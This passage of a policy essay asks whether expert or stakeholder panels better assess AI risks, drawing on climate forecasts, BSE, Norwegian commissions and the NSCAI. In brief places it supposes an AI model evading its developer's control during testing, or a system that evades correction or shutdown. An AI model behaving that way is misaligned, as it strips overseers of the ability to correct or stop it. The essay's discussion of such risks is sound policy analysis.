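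The change came when radiation specialists recommended judging the dose to people instead of the concentration in meat. Surveys in 2010 and 2011 put the dose to the most exposed consumers at no more than 0.21 millisieverts a year, below the reference level of 1. Stakeholders had helped to keep the controls in place as a costly precaution, but the controls ended in June 2012, after 26 years, because of the specialists' new calculation.

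Cumbria is one of many such cases. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* notes that researchers have repeatedly described local knowledge as more sensitive to local realities than expert accounts. It also calls such cases favoured sites for studying public discontent with experts. Researchers drawn to open conflicts will hear less about the times when the experts were right and nobody complained, so these cases cannot show how often local people know better.

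A group can also identify a wider range of harms without changing its members. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared participants who discussed stories about healthcare AI with a control group. In the control group, 79% of the harms named fell into three of 17 types: damage to health, loss of services and loss of privacy. By a standard measure of diversity, the control group's answers were as varied as if they had been spread evenly across about 5 types, compared with about 13 for the discussion group. A wider range may include more fanciful harms as well as more real ones. Still, a panel of specialists might gain some of the breadth that defenders of broad panels want by changing how it discusses harms.

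### Putting present harms first

The claim about priorities has prominent supporters. In 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and the US National AI Advisory Committee issued a statement on existential risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues from the viewpoint of poorer countries that when wealthy groups in the global North treat human extinction as the most important risk, they may overlook people whom technology is already harming, for example through the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered before large language models existed. The article also says that existential risks should not be dismissed entirely.

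There are sensible reasons to give present harms priority. Investigators can check whether a present harm occurred, and officials can see whether a remedy worked. They can't do either for a warning about a future catastrophe, and the people who issue such warnings face few consequences if they are wrong.

But regulators have long acted on harms they could not yet observe. When President Nixon set up the EPA in 1970, his message was about pollution that people could see and reduce. Jasanoff describes how Congress and the courts soon moved the agency towards preventing possible future damage, and in 1976 a court held that it did not have to wait for certainty. *Big bang, low bar*, which examines the *Nature* editorial, takes its title from the opposing principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention.

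The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more developed argument against organising policy around speculative catastrophe. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but which they still call normal. Such technologies take effect in stages. In Narayanan's World Bank slides, inventors produce a method or capability, companies turn it into products, early users try the products, and finally people and organisations adapt to them. There is a large gap between models and products, and testing a model does not reveal whether a product built on it will be useful.

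If AI's effects arrive that way, staff in hospitals, offices and schools will learn much of what matters as they adopt it. That would support giving them seats on advisory bodies, although the essay is about policy in general, not committees.

Narayanan and Kapoor do consider catastrophic risks. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by a critic who writes as oliviahelens, summarises them as wanting policymakers to reduce uncertainty and rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from shocks. Vaccine stockpiles, for example, help whether a pathogen comes from nature or from someone with an AI model. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

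That warning is conditional, and its strength depends on how likely AI is to be normal. Suppose a drastic measure does 1 unit of harm if AI is normal and prevents 100 units of harm if it is not. The measure is worth taking when the chance *p* that AI is not normal satisfies 100*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* is above about 1%. If the measure does 10 units of harm, *p* must be above about 9%. Nobody knows these numbers, so measures that do some good in either case are attractive, but they may not be enough if the loss is irreversible.

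*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that it does not follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion guide to their essay in September 2025 and are expanding the essay into a book. The Authors Alliance event notice *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026) still presents their thesis in its original terms.

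The thesis offers little support for rejecting all regulation. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that the argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out other harms

Many who put present harms first also claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

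One group read five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

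The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The effects on ratings of immediate harms were much less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the earlier study | Change in the June study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (*p* < 0.01) | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | +0.36 (*p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |
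| Impact (scale of 1 to 10) | −0.42 (*p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |

The *p*-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant. The only change that suggested distraction was the fall in perceived impact in May, which narrowly missed that threshold and did not appear again in the larger June study. In June, people in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe, and AI as more capable of causing them.

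This is good evidence against one form of crowding out on a committee. Members who hear a presentation on loss of control probably do not stop caring about biased recruitment tools. But a committee has to divide limited time between its concerns, which the survey participants did not have to do. A panel that uses three of its ten meetings to discuss loss of control has seven left for everything else, however concerned its members remain. The participants also read a few headlines once and answered alone, while committee members argue for months and have to agree on a text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiment does not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

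Evidence from public debate has a similar limit. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the claim that discussing extinction distracts from immediate harms, partly because attention to those harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside discussion of extinction. But when overall interest in AI is rising, both subjects can gain attention even if one takes some from the other. A direct test would give similar panels different opening briefings and compare how many hours and pages they then devoted to each harm.

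The opposite effect may matter more for stakeholder-heavy panels, whose critics fear that attention to present harms draws attention away from catastrophic risks. Hoes and Gilardi's main results do not cover how headlines about immediate harms affected people's concern about extinction.

### Capabilities that nobody has used yet

People's experience of using AI systems cannot reveal what an unreleased system can do. The caseworker who knows every fault of the fraud-ranking program has no experience of a model still inside a developer's laboratory. If that model could help a novice make a pathogen, its testers would be the first people able to find out. After release, the first users to discover this may be people who want the pathogen.

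Narayanan and Kapoor's stages offer only a partial answer. Gradual adoption gives society time to notice changes in employment or schooling, because these depend on millions of people using AI. It gives much less warning of harms that don't depend on widespread use. A biological attack might need only one capable user, and a model could evade its developer's control during testing, before it has any customers.

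The Cumbrian case supports both this reply and the defenders' argument. The scientists went wrong because they applied what they knew about clay to a soil they had not studied. A panel that judges the next generation of AI only by its members' experience of the present one would make the same kind of mistake.

Experience using a system can still improve the assessment of a severe risk once someone has identified it. Suppose a developer's safety plan relies on a night-shift operator to shut down a system that misbehaves. An AI specialist can say whether the shutdown command would work, while an experienced operator can say how many false alarms the staff already ignore each night and whether anyone would dare to stop the system without first phoning a manager.

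## The case that expert panels also understate severe outcomes

Sceptics of expert committees doubt that a panel of scientists would report the full extent of a severe risk. Critics of stakeholder-heavy panels usually assume that it would. The sceptics argue that scientific training makes people wary of alarming conclusions, and that a committee drawn from a few disciplines can misjudge a danger that none of its members has studied. If they are right, a government that replaced executives and campaigners with professors might get reports that cited more sources but still played down the worst outcomes.

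The best evidence comes from climate science and from a cattle disease, because researchers can compare what scientists forecast decades ago with what happened.

### Erring on the side of least drama

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues proposed that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" by demanding stronger evidence for surprising or alarming conclusions than for familiar or reassuring ones. This habit would push forecasts towards milder outcomes, whereas ordinary mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth.

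The proposed cause is a set of norms most scientists regard as virtues: restraint, objectivity, scepticism and dispassion. A forecast that the sea will flood whole cities provokes emotion, and many scientists feel emotion has no place in their work. Reputation adds to the effect, because colleagues may see a scientist who raises a false alarm as gullible and one who waits for more data as careful. The climate scientist James Hansen argued that his colleagues fear "crying wolf" more than "fiddling while Rome burns".

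Statistical convention also tends to make panels understate severe outcomes. The usual tests are designed mainly to avoid Type 1 errors (believing in an effect that does not exist) rather than Type 2 errors (missing one that does). Suppose researchers give 100 novices an AI model and another 100 only a search engine, and the model doubles the share who complete a hazardous laboratory task, from 5% to 10%. A trial of that size has only about a 27% chance of finding a statistically significant effect. A panel that followed the convention correctly would therefore usually report "no significant effect" and miss a real danger.

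Political pressure is an obvious alternative explanation, since opponents of climate policy have accused scientists of alarmism. Brysse and colleagues accept that it contributes, but they point to similar reluctance in the 1980s, when many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, even though no industry had a stake in the dispute. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote that his colleagues preferred whichever explanation satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". Geologists had a particular reason to resist, because their discipline had spent more than a century replacing explanations based on biblical floods with ones based on gradual change. AI researchers have no such history, so the example may not apply to them.

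The thesis matters for advisory bodies because its proponents suspect that the tendency is stronger in groups writing an assessment than in scientists working alone. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the published reports. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, said that both had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. These are two insiders' impressions, and nobody recorded the authors' private estimates at the time.

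### Forecasts and outcomes

To test the accusation of alarmism, Brysse and colleagues gathered earlier studies that had compared the IPCC's projections with observations.

| Subject | What the IPCC projected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level (2001 report) | A rise of less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| Temperature (2001 report) | A range of possible warming | 0.33°C in the 16 years from 1990, in the upper part of the range |
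| Summer sea ice in the Arctic (2007 report) | A gradual decline | A far faster decline, to below the worst case |
| Temperature and sea level (first report, 1990) | Faster warming and a higher median rise in sea level | Both came in lower |

The record leans towards underestimates, but less than the name of the thesis suggests. The temperature forecasts in the first report were too high, when the panel was new and had less of a reputation to protect, and later ones were about right. Several of the studies also used much of the same data, and one mistake about melting ice produces errors in both the ice and sea-level forecasts, so counting these results separately makes the pattern look firmer than it is.

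Another of the comparisons looks weaker now, because a decade of fast growth in emissions was poor evidence about the whole century. Carbon dioxide emissions in the 2000s followed the highest of the scenarios that scientists had drawn up in 1999. Brysse and colleagues offered this as one more underestimate, though they cautioned about such short periods. *The battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*, from the conservative American think tank AEI, cites a 2017 paper that found later scenarios of this kind, which assume a vast expansion of coal, "exceptionally unlikely".

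Some climate scientists reject the thesis altogether. A contributor to the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) argued that the examples show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning, which leads scientists to leave out whatever they cannot calculate, whether or not it is frightening. The contributor also warned that the thesis lets people dismiss any scientist who disputes an exciting doomsday mechanism. This is a serious problem for applying the thesis to AI. If a panel of computer scientists examines loss of control and judges it unlikely, a believer in the thesis can attribute the judgement to professional timidity, and then no expert finding could count against the danger.

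In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the geologist Summer Praetorius objects to judging forecasters by individual heatwaves and hurricanes, which nobody can predict decades ahead. She considers the IPCC's long-term projections quite accurate.

The dinosaur dispute fits the original thesis better than RealClimate's alternative, because the case for a meteorite rested on measurements of a rare metal, iridium, in the rock. Most of the climate examples fit both explanations. Telling the two explanations apart requires looking closely at how a particular group of scientists decided what to leave out.

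### The West Antarctic ice sheet

The break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea levels by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few thousand years. In its 2001 report, the IPCC expected the sheet to remain stable until 2100 and gave a highly uncertain upper limit for how fast it might lose ice after that. In 2007, the IPCC made no prediction for either period.

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to find out why. An ice sheet loses ice when its surface melts and when its glaciers flow into the sea. Modellers could calculate surface melting reasonably well. But in the years before the 2007 report, parts of West Antarctica were observed changing much faster than the models of ice flow had simulated, which discredited those models when there was nothing to replace them.

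According to Brysse and colleagues' reconstruction, the 2007 report could have taken at least four approaches. It could have used the models anyway and described their faults. It could have published a range of rough estimates from simpler methods, although most of that work had not yet passed peer review. It could also have presented its total as a probable minimum. Instead, it added up the parts that were considered reliable and assumed that the flow of ice would stay as it was.

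The resulting allowance was small. The IPCC (2007) chapter assumed that the recent contribution from faster-flowing ice, 0.32 millimetres a year, would "persist unchanged", which comes to 3.5 centimetres over 110 years. The published range for sea-level rise by the 2090s was 18 to 59 centimetres, and the table described it as excluding future rapid changes in ice flow.

The IPCC (2007) also calculated what would happen if that assumption was wrong. If the recent loss of ice proved temporary, the projection would fall by 2 centimetres, according to a figure caption in the report. If the loss grew in step with global temperature, the upper ends of the ranges would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres, according to the *Summary for Policymakers*. The possible underestimate was therefore five to ten times as large as the possible overestimate, and the main range included neither. The summary added that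 larger values "cannot be excluded" and that scientists understood too little to give a best estimate or an upper bound.

Some readers repeated that warning. GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*, a chart from an environmental information centre in Norway, extends the bar upwards to allow for faster ice flow and quotes the caveat beneath it. But according to O'Reilly and colleagues, many readers gave the numbers more weight than the text. A coastal planner who took 59 centimetres as the worst case would have treated it as an upper limit, though its authors had refused to call it one. Within a few years, individual scientists were publishing estimates of up to 2 metres.

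This report would earn a high grade, "assessed", on the recognition scale because it explains how faster ice flow would raise sea levels and discusses the strength of the evidence. Yet its most quoted number leaves that risk out. An AI report could likewise earn a high grade for discussing loss of control on page 60 while omitting it from the ranked table on page 3.

It is less clear whether scientific norms caused the omission. Other IPCC authors presumably shared those norms but made different choices. The team working on climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, published the full spread of plausible values, and the working group on climate impacts gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution. O'Reilly and colleagues attribute the omission mainly to the new observations, and say that new writing teams and the IPCC's division of the subject between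 chapters made the problem worse. Their interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, and several authors maintained that they had made the best judgement possible at the time.

The climate scientist Judith Curry, often a critic of the IPCC, found no misconduct in the episode. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), she faults the 2001 report for overconfidence and the 2007 report for not explaining what had changed. She would have published every plausible scenario, including rough calculations, with a verbal judgement of how likely each was. This approach would also suit an AI panel whose members cannot agree on a probability, and the panel could adopt it without changing its membership.

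Government delegates take part in the IPCC's work, so it is an imperfect example of a body without stakeholders. But the delegates did not introduce the assumption of unchanged flow, which was already in the scientists' own chapter.

### The Southwood Working Party

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. It spread through British herds in the 1980s because farmers used feed that contained the remains of other animals. In April 1988 ministers appointed a small group of scientists to advise on what the disease meant for animals and people.

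Parliament's official record, Hansard, lists the four members in *Bovine spongiform encephalopathy*. The chairman, Sir Richard Southwood, was professor of zoology at Oxford. W. B. Martin had directed an animal disease research association in Edinburgh. Anthony Epstein, a virologist, worked in clinical medicine at Oxford, and Sir John Walton, a neurologist, was president of the General Medical Council. Nobody represented farmers, meat companies or consumers. The four covered a good range of animal and human medicine, but none held a post devoted to the small family of brain diseases that includes BSE.

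In February 1989 the working party reported that the risk of transmission to humans appeared remote and that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health. It reasoned largely from scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for about two centuries without any sign of infecting people. The comparison was sensible, but the working party also thought that cattle had probably caught BSE from sheep remains in their feed, which would mean the infection had already crossed between species and might do so again.

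The members knew they might be wrong and said that, if they were, the implications would be "extremely serious". In the terms used for AI risks, they had described a low-probability, high-severity risk.

Ministers repeated the first half in the statement that accompanied publication, recorded in Hansard, telling Parliament that the risk of transmission to humans "appears remote". Five weeks later the MP Ron Davies asked whether the ministry had assessed the danger of eating products from cattle that were incubating BSE but did not yet look ill. The question mattered because, although the authorities were already destroying cattle with visible symptoms on the working party's advice, infected animals that seemed healthy could still enter the food supply. According to Hansard (1989), the junior minister Donald Thompson did not mention the incubating cattle or the caveat, and replied only that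 the Southwood report described any implications for human health as most unlikely.

The finding remained the basis of government policy until March 1996, when ministers announced that BSE had probably caused a new, fatal brain disease in people. The disease has since killed more than 170 people in Britain.

That outcome does not prove that "remote" was a bad estimate, because unlikely things sometimes happen. A private letter from the chairman, Southwood, is better evidence. Farmers Weekly's *Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989* (1998) reports that in July 1989 he expressed anxiety about a "moderately high" risk of transmission through injected cattle serum, an ingredient of some vaccines and medicines. The letter doesn't contradict the published finding, because he wrote it five months after the report and injection is a more direct route than eating beef. But it does show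 that a reader who knew only the word "remote" had a less worrying picture of the risk than the chairman did.

Scientific caution is only one possible reason for the mild wording. Southwood told the official inquiry into BSE that, before the group started work, the ministry's most senior official, Sir Derek Andrews, had said he hoped its recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews disputed this and said there was no record of any remark with that meaning. Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998), which reported the exchange, also reports Southwood saying he worried about being pilloried for wasting public money. If his memory was accurate, four independent scientists felt some of the pressure that critics expect industry representatives to bring to a panel.

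In *'Too secret...too late'*, written after the crisis, Southwood put much of the blame on the agriculture ministry, which he judged had been too soft on industry and had read the scientific advice too optimistically. He was defending his own work, but Thompson's answer to Davies supports the second criticism. The working party did understate the probability, as far as anyone can tell with hindsight, but it had stated the severity, which Thompson left out.

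### The Arctic ozone warning of 1992

A fair test of the sceptics' position should also include cases where experts warned of something that did not happen. In January 1992, scientists on a NASA mission measured greatly raised levels of chlorine monoxide, a chemical that destroys ozone, high above the Arctic. On 3 February they announced that a major ozone hole like Antarctica's could open there in the spring.

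Ozone destruction on that scale also needs very cold air, in which cloud particles form and provide surfaces for the reactions. The chemistry was right, but the late winter turned out warmer than expected, so the clouds did not form and no hole appeared. NASA had said "could", but newspapers treated the warning as a failed prediction. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of creating panic for ideological reasons, and a scientist at another federal agency implied that the affair was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said there would be no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell".

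Brysse and colleagues use the episode to show how scientists learn to avoid drama. The warning damaged NASA's reputation at once. Nineteen years later, after an unusually long cold spell, an Arctic hole comparable to some Antarctic ones did open, too late to repair the damage. Brysse and colleagues also say they know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for being too mild. The *New York Times* article that Praetorius criticised has since made that complaint, so scientists now face some pressure in the other direction too.

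The episode is an imperfect counterexample because the NASA team was a research mission and wasn't slowed by committee review. It shows that scientists can warn of danger when they have striking new measurements and can publish quickly. Developers' safety researchers are in a similar position when they find a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. An advisory panel usually hears of such results later and has to agree on how to interpret them.

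Overstatement also happens more slowly, when officials adopt an alarming result before other scientists have checked it. Lipscomb (2025) argues that an influential study projecting a rapid rise in sea level from the retreat of Antarctic ice rested on evidence too weak to guide spending on coastal defences. Acting on such results too early can lead to the wrong precautions, and to confusion when the forecast changes. Lipscomb recommends waiting until a diverse group of experts has judged the evidence strong enough. Waiting is sensible for a sea wall, which a city can usually raise later, but it suits AI less well where the harm could be irreversible and could arrive before the experts have finished.

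Critics call one assessment of the ice sheet too cautious and one study of it premature. It will take decades of sea-level observations to settle either dispute.

### Telling the two positions apart

Critics of stakeholder panels mainly blame members' interests for the omission of severe risks, so they expect a committee with no stakeholder members to assess risks that stakeholder-heavy panels omit. Sceptics of expert panels mainly blame scientific caution, and expect such a committee to omit the same risks even if none of its members has a stake in the outcome. The UN's new scientific panel on AI, whose members serve as individuals, allows a partial test.

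The ice-sheet and BSE cases fit the second prediction, but they test only half of it. They show that scientists can understate a danger, but not whether other people would understate it less. No panel of farmers, butchers and consumer groups examined BSE in 1988 with the same evidence, so nobody knows whether it would have done better. The meat trade might have objected even to "remote", and a consumer group might have insisted on putting the caveat in the first paragraph.

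A fair comparison would give both kinds of panel the same mandate, evidence and rule for adopting a text, since a strict consensus rule removes disputed warnings regardless of who the members are. It would also ask each member for a private, anonymous estimate before any discussion. If the scientists' private estimates were higher than the published one, as Shanklin believed of his colleagues, the problem would be how the group writes its reports. If the private estimates were also low, the members' training or range of knowledge would be a better explanation, and adding people from other disciplines might help.

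AI also makes it possible to tell a dislike of drama from a preference for numbers, because testers can count how often a model breaks into a simulated computer network, but nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of a future system. Scientists who avoid drama should soften their account of both dangers, while those who merely prefer numbers should report the break-ins in full, however alarming, and say little about loss of control. An expert panel that showed the second pattern would need a rule requiring it to describe the risks it cannot quantify, and changing its members would make little difference.

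## The case that mandate, staff and agenda matter more than membership

Only the people who write a panel's terms could require it to describe risks it cannot quantify. Some researchers think these people hold much of the power over advisory bodies. In their view, the government department or legislature that sets up a body largely determines its report by writing the mandate, staffing the secretariat and arranging the meetings. If they are right, replacing executives with professors would change less than critics of stakeholder panels expect.

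The view is plausible partly because members usually work part-time. Suppose twelve members each work two days a month for nine months, the deadline of the EU's 2018 expert group, while four full-time staff each work 20 days a month. The members would contribute 216 working days (12 × 2 × 9) and the staff 720 (4 × 20 × 9), or 77% of the total.

### How a sponsor can shape a report

Suppose a ministry wants AI companies to invest in its country. It appoints an honest, well-qualified panel to advise on AI and never asks anyone to leave anything out.

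The ministry first chooses the question. A member who raises loss of control will seem to be straying from the subject if the question is how the country can gain most from AI, but doing the job if it is what could go wrong with advanced AI.

A panel's deadline and budget limit what it can find out. Members can summarise published research on biased recruitment tools in a week, but a trial of whether a model helps novices handle pathogens might take most of a year and cost more than the panel has. Without time or money for tests, the panel depends on what companies choose to tell it.

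Staff usually propose the witnesses. If they invite eight companies that use AI and one safety researcher, the panel will hear more about adoption than about technical risks. The most important evidence, such as a developer's tests of an unreleased model, may be confidential. The ministry can obtain it for the whole panel, or show it only to members with security clearance, who then cannot tell the others why they are worried.

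Working groups matter because each one has to produce something. If an advisory body has groups on jobs, public services and investment, they will write three chapters, and nobody will be responsible for covering loss of control. A fourth group on safety would almost certainly write a chapter about it.

Whoever writes the first draft decides which points members must argue to add or remove. Under a strict consensus rule, a subject missing from that draft is likely to stay missing. Finally, someone condenses 200 pages into three for the minister. If that person leaves out a risk, it becomes "absent" on the recognition scale for the minister, even if it scores at the top of the scale in the full report.

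If mandate, staff and agenda matter more than membership, an advisory body's reports should follow its sponsor's priorities, which may or may not mean neglecting rare dangers. A ministry that feared catastrophe could use its control over all three factors to get severe risks into a report.

### Who writes Norwegian commission reports

The most systematic measurements come from Norway, where the Cabinet appoints temporary commissions to study a problem and recommend solutions. *Experts in governance* (Christensen, Hesstvedt and colleagues, 2025) describes such commissions as a key route for expert knowledge into policy in the Nordic countries.

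For *Political and administrative control of expert groups* (2021), Hesstvedt and Christensen interviewed 11 academics and 15 civil servants with experience of commissions, in most cases more than one. They then looked for the same patterns in data on 413 commissions that reported between 1990 and 2018 and had at least one academic member. The data covered about 4,000 members and 1,450 secretaries, the staff who serve a commission.

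| Role on the commission | Share who were academics | Share who were ministry civil servants |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 48% | 4% |
| Member | 26% | 10% |
| Secretary | 6% | 63% |

The secretaries usually gathered the data and did much of the writing, and most of them came from ministries, so the list of chairs alone gives the misleading impression that academics ran the system. The average commission had 3.5 secretaries, of whom 1.7 worked for the ministry that had appointed it.

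In the interviews, politicians appeared to exert their influence before a commission started work. One health ministry official recalled terms of reference that made it "pretty explicit that we were supposed to propose cuts". None of the civil servants could remember a minister intervening after a commission had started work.

Ministry staff intervened in the commissions' work. A researcher said the secretariat rewrote much of a chapter between meetings, deleting points the members had agreed on and adding new ones. An academic who chaired a commission for the finance ministry told the secretaries to follow the chair's instructions instead of the ministry's, and said they "got furious". The finance ministry placed the most staff in secretariats and the most senior officials among the members, while the culture ministry placed the fewest.

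To check for partisan selection, Hesstvedt and Christensen also counted academics who had served on several commissions, all under left-leaning governments or all under centre-right ones. They made up about 22% of the academics on an average commission. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because chance alone would produce many such people. If each side made half the appointments and ignored politics, an academic appointed twice would have a 50% chance of getting both appointments from the same side.

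A larger gap is that the study measured attempts at control, not their results. Nobody checked whether commissions with more ministry secretaries wrote reports closer to the ministry's views. Most of the academics also valued the secretaries' knowledge of the subject, so some commissions may have had many ministry secretaries partly because they needed competent help. The interviews show that some secretaries changed texts against members' wishes, but not how often this happened.

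Hesstvedt and Christensen found that ministry officials were about as present on commissions with many academics as on those with few. This suggests that replacing stakeholders with professors would not reduce officials' control over the drafting. The study excluded commissions without academics, so it does not show whether the same is true of panels made up entirely of stakeholders. Hesstvedt and Christensen expect their findings to apply better in northern Europe than in countries with more politicised civil services, such as the United States.

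Researchers studying the European Commission's expert groups first had to find out how many there were. The political scientist Torbjörn Larsson studied the groups' part in setting the EU's agenda, on which there was little research. Cronin (2003) reported that Larsson counted more than 1,300 groups and found that some departments had no up-to-date details of their own links with them. The Commission has since tightened its rules and says the 2016 version made the system more robust, inclusive and transparent.

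Departments still supply the secretariats under those rules. But the book *The European Commission, Expert Groups, and the Policy Process* argues that people who see the groups as purely technocratic may overlook the groups' influence on political choices. If the groups have such influence, they are doing more than writing down what departments want. Counting the groups or reading the rules cannot show how often officials alter a group's text.

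### A US commission with a mandate to advance AI

A lawsuit forced the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to release many of its records, so it can be examined more closely. Congress created the commission in August 2018, and the commission approved its final report on 1 March 2021.

The law required NSCAI to "consider the methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for national security. The *Preface* to its final report lists nine subjects that Congress wanted it to examine. Six are competitiveness, technological advantage, international trends, investment, the workforce and data. The other three are the risks of military use, ethics and the future evolution of AI. The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm* quotes the clause on military risks, which mentions humanitarian law and "escalation dynamics", the ways a conflict can grow.

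The mandate directed the commission to nine subjects, and loss of control was not one of them. But the clause on AI's evolution also covered "appropriate mechanisms for managing such technology", which was broad enough to include loss of control.

The defence and commerce secretaries and the senior members of six congressional committees chose the 15 commissioners. EPIC, a privacy group that later sued the commission, lists them with their employers. The chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. Four others held senior posts at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Two technology investors, a defence consultant and a director at a contract research institute bring the number with affected employers to eight. The commission was therefore stakeholder-heavy if all eight count, but not if only those from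 the large technology companies do.

Legally, however, all 15 were federal employees, and Schmidt filed a 38-page ethics disclosure. In the vote on the final report, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. One of them called for large new investments in AI research.

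### The commission's staff, money and meetings

NSCAI's *Staff List* names 44 staff, 23 interns and many outside contributors. Of the staff, 29 worked in research and analysis, nearly two for each commissioner, though they may not all have served at the same time. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanks government departments for lending civilian and military personnel. The government therefore supplied part of the commission's staff while the commission was examining the government's use of AI. According to EPIC, the Defense Department also helped set up and fund the commission.

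NSCAI staff had some control over the commission's agenda. An index of withheld documents (NSCAI, 2020) describes a draft agenda from April 2019 in which staff proposed topics for a working group. The commission withheld the agenda itself, so outsiders don't know what the topics were. The commission had four working groups and three special projects, one of them on responsible and ethical use.

FDD (2025), a Washington think tank drawing lessons from another congressional commission, advises hiring staff with long experience in Congress and turning recommendations into draft laws. NSCAI also supplied draft laws. This is a good way to get advice adopted, but it may favour problems that already have a legislative remedy over dangers nobody yet knows how to regulate.

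Time was a less serious constraint. NSCAI (2020) slides show that the final report was due in October 2020, and Congress later moved the date to March 2021. With two years of work and dozens of staff, the commission could have examined loss of control if it had wanted to.

The commission met in private for its first year. It held five full meetings between March 2019 and January 2020, and received more than 100 briefings. EPIC asked for the commission's records and sued in September 2019. In December a judge ruled that the commission had to comply with the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request existing government records.

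The government then argued that a body covered by that law could not also fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The US District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (June 2020). It treated the two laws as complementary, so the commission had to obey both and open its meetings.

NSCAI was ordered to open its meetings after it had organised its working groups and published an interim report. Outsiders could comment on its proposals but had little chance to influence which subjects it took up first. EPIC (2020) points out that a briefing on good practice the commission received in early 2019 made no recommendations about public participation. NSCAI nevertheless presents its openness as its own commitment, citing five public sessions lasting about 15 hours, more than 2,500 pages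 of released records and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment.

### Technical failure and loss of control in the final report

The commission took technical failure seriously. NSCAI's official summary of chapter 7, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, says that AI systems are often brittle at the limits of their abilities, that those limits are hard to predict, and that attackers can exploit weaknesses. It recommends more research on security and robustness, continuous testing, and designs that limit the damage when a system fails.

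The official summary of chapter 4, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, warns that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* notes that the commission's reasons included system failures, unknown interactions between systems and the speed of automated fighting. For example, two countries' weapons might react to each other faster than commanders could stop them. The commission urged the United States to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

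Whether that counts as loss of control depends on how broadly the term is defined. Commanders would be unable to stop events in time, but each weapon might still obey any order that reached it. Neither summary mentions the case that worries many AI researchers, in which a system evades correction or shutdown.

| Risk | What the two official summaries contain | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | An account of brittle and insecure systems, with proposals for research, testing and standards | Made the subject of a recommendation |
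| Loss of control through rapid military escalation | A warning about unintended conflict, with proposals on nuclear weapons and talks with rivals | Made the subject of a recommendation |
| Loss of control over a system that evades correction | Nothing | Absent |

These grades are for the summaries. The full report is far longer and could earn a higher grade in the last row. The gap also matters less in practice than it appears to in the table, because the tests and monitoring the commission wanted could help reveal an evasive system too.

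The commission had heard about this danger in September 2020, when three organisations that study severe AI risks responded to its request for comments. GCRI, Future of Life Institute and CHAI's *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) named a mismatch between an AI system's objectives and human goals as one possible cause of dangerous failures. It also urged forecasters to pay particular attention to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. At that time the case for loss of control rested more on theory than on tests of existing models, so omitting it in early 2021 would be weaker evidence of underweighting the risk than omitting it today.

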